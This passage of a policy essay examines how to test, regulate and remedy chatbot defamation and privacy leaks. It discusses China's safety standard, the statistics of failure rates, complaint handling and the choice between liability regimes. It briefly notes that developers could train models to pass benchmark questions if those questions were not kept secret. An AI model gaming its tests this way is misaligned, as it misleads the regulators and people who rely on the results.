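China has a national standard with numerical pass marks for AI services offered to the public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks, including damage to a person's reputation or honour, violations of privacy and personal-information rights, infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.

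A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover every language the service supports, and update them every month. Staff choose at least 1,000 of the questions at random and check the answers by hand. Software checks the answers to another random selection of at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

This pass mark gives someone like Brack little protection. The developer needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks that concern politics, public order and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others. Reputation, honour, privacy and personal information could therefore account for 80 of the 2,000 questions, or 4%. A service that failed all 80 and answered everything else safely would score about 96% and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions are enough to measure only a very high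 failure rate.

The standard handles refusals better. Staff ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. But the questions it should refuse need to cover only the same 17 risks, and the ones it should answer concern subjects such as Chinese culture, history, gender and health, so a model that refused every question about a criminal conviction could still pass.

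The standard also covers training data. Inspectors check at least 4,000 random items, and the developer fails if even one contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard considers it unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

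### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model answers 3,000 test questions without making one false accusation. Its true failure rate might be zero, but it might also be 0.1%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a failure. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. For *n* independent trials without a failure, it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

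| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day, if the model gives a million such answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The Chinese inspection of training data has the same limitation. If none of the 4,000 items inspected contains unlawful personal information, up to 0.075% of the items in the whole collection may still contain some. In a collection of a billion documents, that would be up to 750,000 documents.

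The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but questions about the same person are not. A tester who asks 30 questions about each of 100 people has 3,000 answers, but if the model tends to get certain people wrong and others right, the number to use in the formula is 100. The upper bound for the share of people whom the model defames is then about 3%. Adding people is therefore better than adding questions about the same people. If the tester divides 3,000 questions equally among five languages, each language has only 600, and its upper bound is 0.5%.

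Three other problems can make a clean result misleading. The marker may miss some false accusations. Real users may ask different questions from the tester's. And the result applies only to the system on the day of the test, while the web pages that a search retrieves keep changing. Developers can make the test questions more realistic by replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, though those conversations mention few people like Brack.

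Testing can reveal that a model breaks a rule that says "never", but passing the tests doesn't prove that the model will always obey it. Russell proposes recalling a system after a single case of defamation. Under that proposal, even a model that defamed someone only once in ten million answers would last about ten days on average if it gave a million answers a day.

A developer can prove compliance by design for a few narrow rules. If a short program deletes every sequence of ten digits from the answers, an inspector can read the code and confirm that none gets through. The program would still remove numbers that users need and miss numbers written out in words. A developer cannot prove compliance with a ban on false accusations this way, because no comparable program can recognise all of them.

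A workable rule could treat every false accusation as a breach that the developer must fix, however rare, but allow release if the rate is low enough. Before release, the developer would have to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a published limit. If the limit were one in 100,000, this would take 300,000 test answers with no false accusations. At two minutes each, marking them by hand would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Software could do most of the marking, but the developer would then have to measure how many false accusations it misses.

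### Handling a complaint

The Standardization Administration of China requires developers to offer a way to complain, such as telephone or email, to set rules and a time limit of their own choosing for handling complaints, and to keep records that show whether they met that limit. A complaint should count from the moment it reaches any official address, even if the developer prefers an online form, as Google did in the Munich case.

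**Identity.** How carefully the developer checks identity should depend on the request. The developer could reasonably accept from anyone a report that a chatbot has invented a conviction, because correcting it harms nobody. Requests to delete true information or to see what a model discloses about someone need stricter checks. Otherwise, a stalker could pose as Brack and use the complaints office to get her address. For the same reason, the developer's reply to a complaint should not repeat the detail it removed.

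The complainant should supply the answer's wording, its date and, if possible, a link to the conversation. A screenshot is useful but easy to fake. The developer should look for the conversation in its own records before asking the question again, because a rare answer may not come back. If a false claim appears once in 10,000 answers, asking 100 times has about a 1% chance of producing it. Being unable to reproduce an answer is therefore a poor reason to reject a complaint. If the conversation belongs to another user, the developer can confirm the wording without revealing who received the answer.

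**Choosing a remedy.** The right fix depends on where the statement came from. The table gives four examples.

| What the chatbot does | First step | Longer-term fix |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a conviction for Brack | Block claims that she committed a crime | Train the model to decline, or require a source for such claims |
| Finds a conviction of another Ottilie Brack online | Stop combining the pages about the two women | Require a second matching detail, such as a town or employer |
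| Repeats a false rumour from a website | Leave out the rumour, or report the evidence against it | Stop treating the website as a reliable source |
| Discloses Brack's home address | Block the address | Delete it from the training data for the next model |

The developer should block Brack's whole name, as OpenAI did with several people's names, only until a narrower fix is ready. Retraining a large model for one complaint is rarely proportionate. If someone is in serious danger, the developer might overwrite their address in the existing model with a false one, as Whiteout does.

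Open models need another method, because the developer does not control the copies that other people run. The model card for the first large Apertus model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, invites people to request the removal of personal data and promises a filter that reflects these requests, but it also states, "Currently no output filter is provided." The use policy, quoted in an Open Source Initiative forum thread called *Apertus*, describes the filter as a file of hash values. A hash is a code that a program calculates from a text, so the file would not have to contain the personal data itself. The policy strongly advises anyone who runs the model to download the filter every six months.

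That is a long wait for someone whose address is public. Installing the filter is also optional. Because changing one character produces a completely different hash, the filter might miss a telephone number with an extra space unless the software first puts all numbers in the same format.

After each fix, a developer should check whether differently worded questions bring the false claim back. It might write 30 questions about the false conviction, some of them leading, in the languages the complainant's community speaks, and ask each one 100 times. It should also ask who testified at the pharmacy trial, to check that the model can still give the true story. It should repeat the test a few weeks later and after every update to the model. By Martin Bernklau's account, Microsoft's first fix lasted three days.

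The developer should keep a record of the complaint, the evidence, the decision and its reasons, and all later test results. This record can show a court that the developer took reasonable care, or that it ignored a warning. Public sources are a poor substitute for it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified the reported responses to 6,893 of them, including corrections, restrictions, lawsuits and denials. They stress that a reported response may be only an announcement, and their data do not show whether it stopped the problem from recurring.

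### Complaints that hide the truth

A minister with a real bribery conviction could report a chatbot's mention of it as a hallucination. If the developer believed him, or did not check, the chatbot would stop mentioning the conviction to millions of people. People already abuse copyright complaints to search engines in a similar way. They have copied an unflattering news article to another website, given the copy an earlier date and reported the original as a copyright violation.

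Liability can make this problem worse. Suppose it costs a developer €10,000 to reject a valid complaint and nothing to block a true statement. Even if only 2% of complaints about convictions are valid, rejecting one without checking has an expected cost of €200. If checking also costs money, the cheapest policy is to accept every complaint unread. The minister benefits, and voters will probably never find out that they lost the information.

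A few requirements would make abuse harder. Complainants should identify the disputed sentence, explain what is wrong with it and face a penalty for knowingly lying. The developer could then block the claim for perhaps two weeks. During that time, a reviewer should check court records and news reports, and the block would end unless the reviewer confirmed it. A newspaper whose accurate article had disappeared from the model's answers should be able to appeal. Developers should also publish how many claims they block and why, without naming private people.

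The reviewer will also get honest complaints about true statements. A man who served a short sentence for theft 25 years ago may have a good privacy argument against a chatbot that mentions the conviction to his new employer. He should be able to make that argument without having to claim the conviction is false. The reviewer can then weigh his privacy against the public's interest in knowing, which would be much stronger if he were standing for parliament.

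### Proof before release or penalties afterwards

Governments could require proof before release, fine developers for failures, let victims claim damages, or impose a duty that begins when someone complains.

Proof before release is the only one of these measures that can prevent harm to the first victims. It also protects people who would never learn what a chatbot had written about them. It makes most sense for open models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them. But the proof can never be complete, and large companies can afford 300,000 test answers much more easily than a university can. A regulator could reduce the university's disadvantage by providing shared questions and volunteers, but it would have to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

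A regulator can run its own tests, so it can fine a developer without waiting for a victim to come forward. To change a developer's behaviour, the fine must be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. If a better source check costs €5 million a year and the regulator would catch a developer without one only one year in five, the fine must exceed €25 million before the check becomes cheaper. Fining a company for each rare failure would discourage it from looking for failures, so it seems better to fine developers that skip the test, misreport its results or ignore complaints.

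Damages are the only option that compensates the victim, but they depend on the victim discovering the defamation. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a day. If one victim in 10,000 discovers the accusation, sues and wins €50,000, the developer pays about €1.8 million a year, and more than 360,000 other people get nothing. So small an amount would give a large company little reason to improve its model.

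A duty that begins only when a developer receives a complaint costs the least to meet, but it doesn't cover harm done before then. It also gives developers a reason to make complaining difficult, unless the law sets a deadline and counts a letter to any of the developer's official addresses as a complaint.

Requiring strict proof before release is reasonable for home addresses and other details that software can recognise, because a developer can refuse the whole category with little loss to users. False accusations would be better handled by a published test with a maximum failure rate in each language, followed by a duty to act on complaints within a fixed time. The developer should pay for both, since it profits from the system. Victims harmed before they can complain would still need damages, and a developer's published failure rate would give them evidence that Mark Walters did not have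 when he sued OpenAI.
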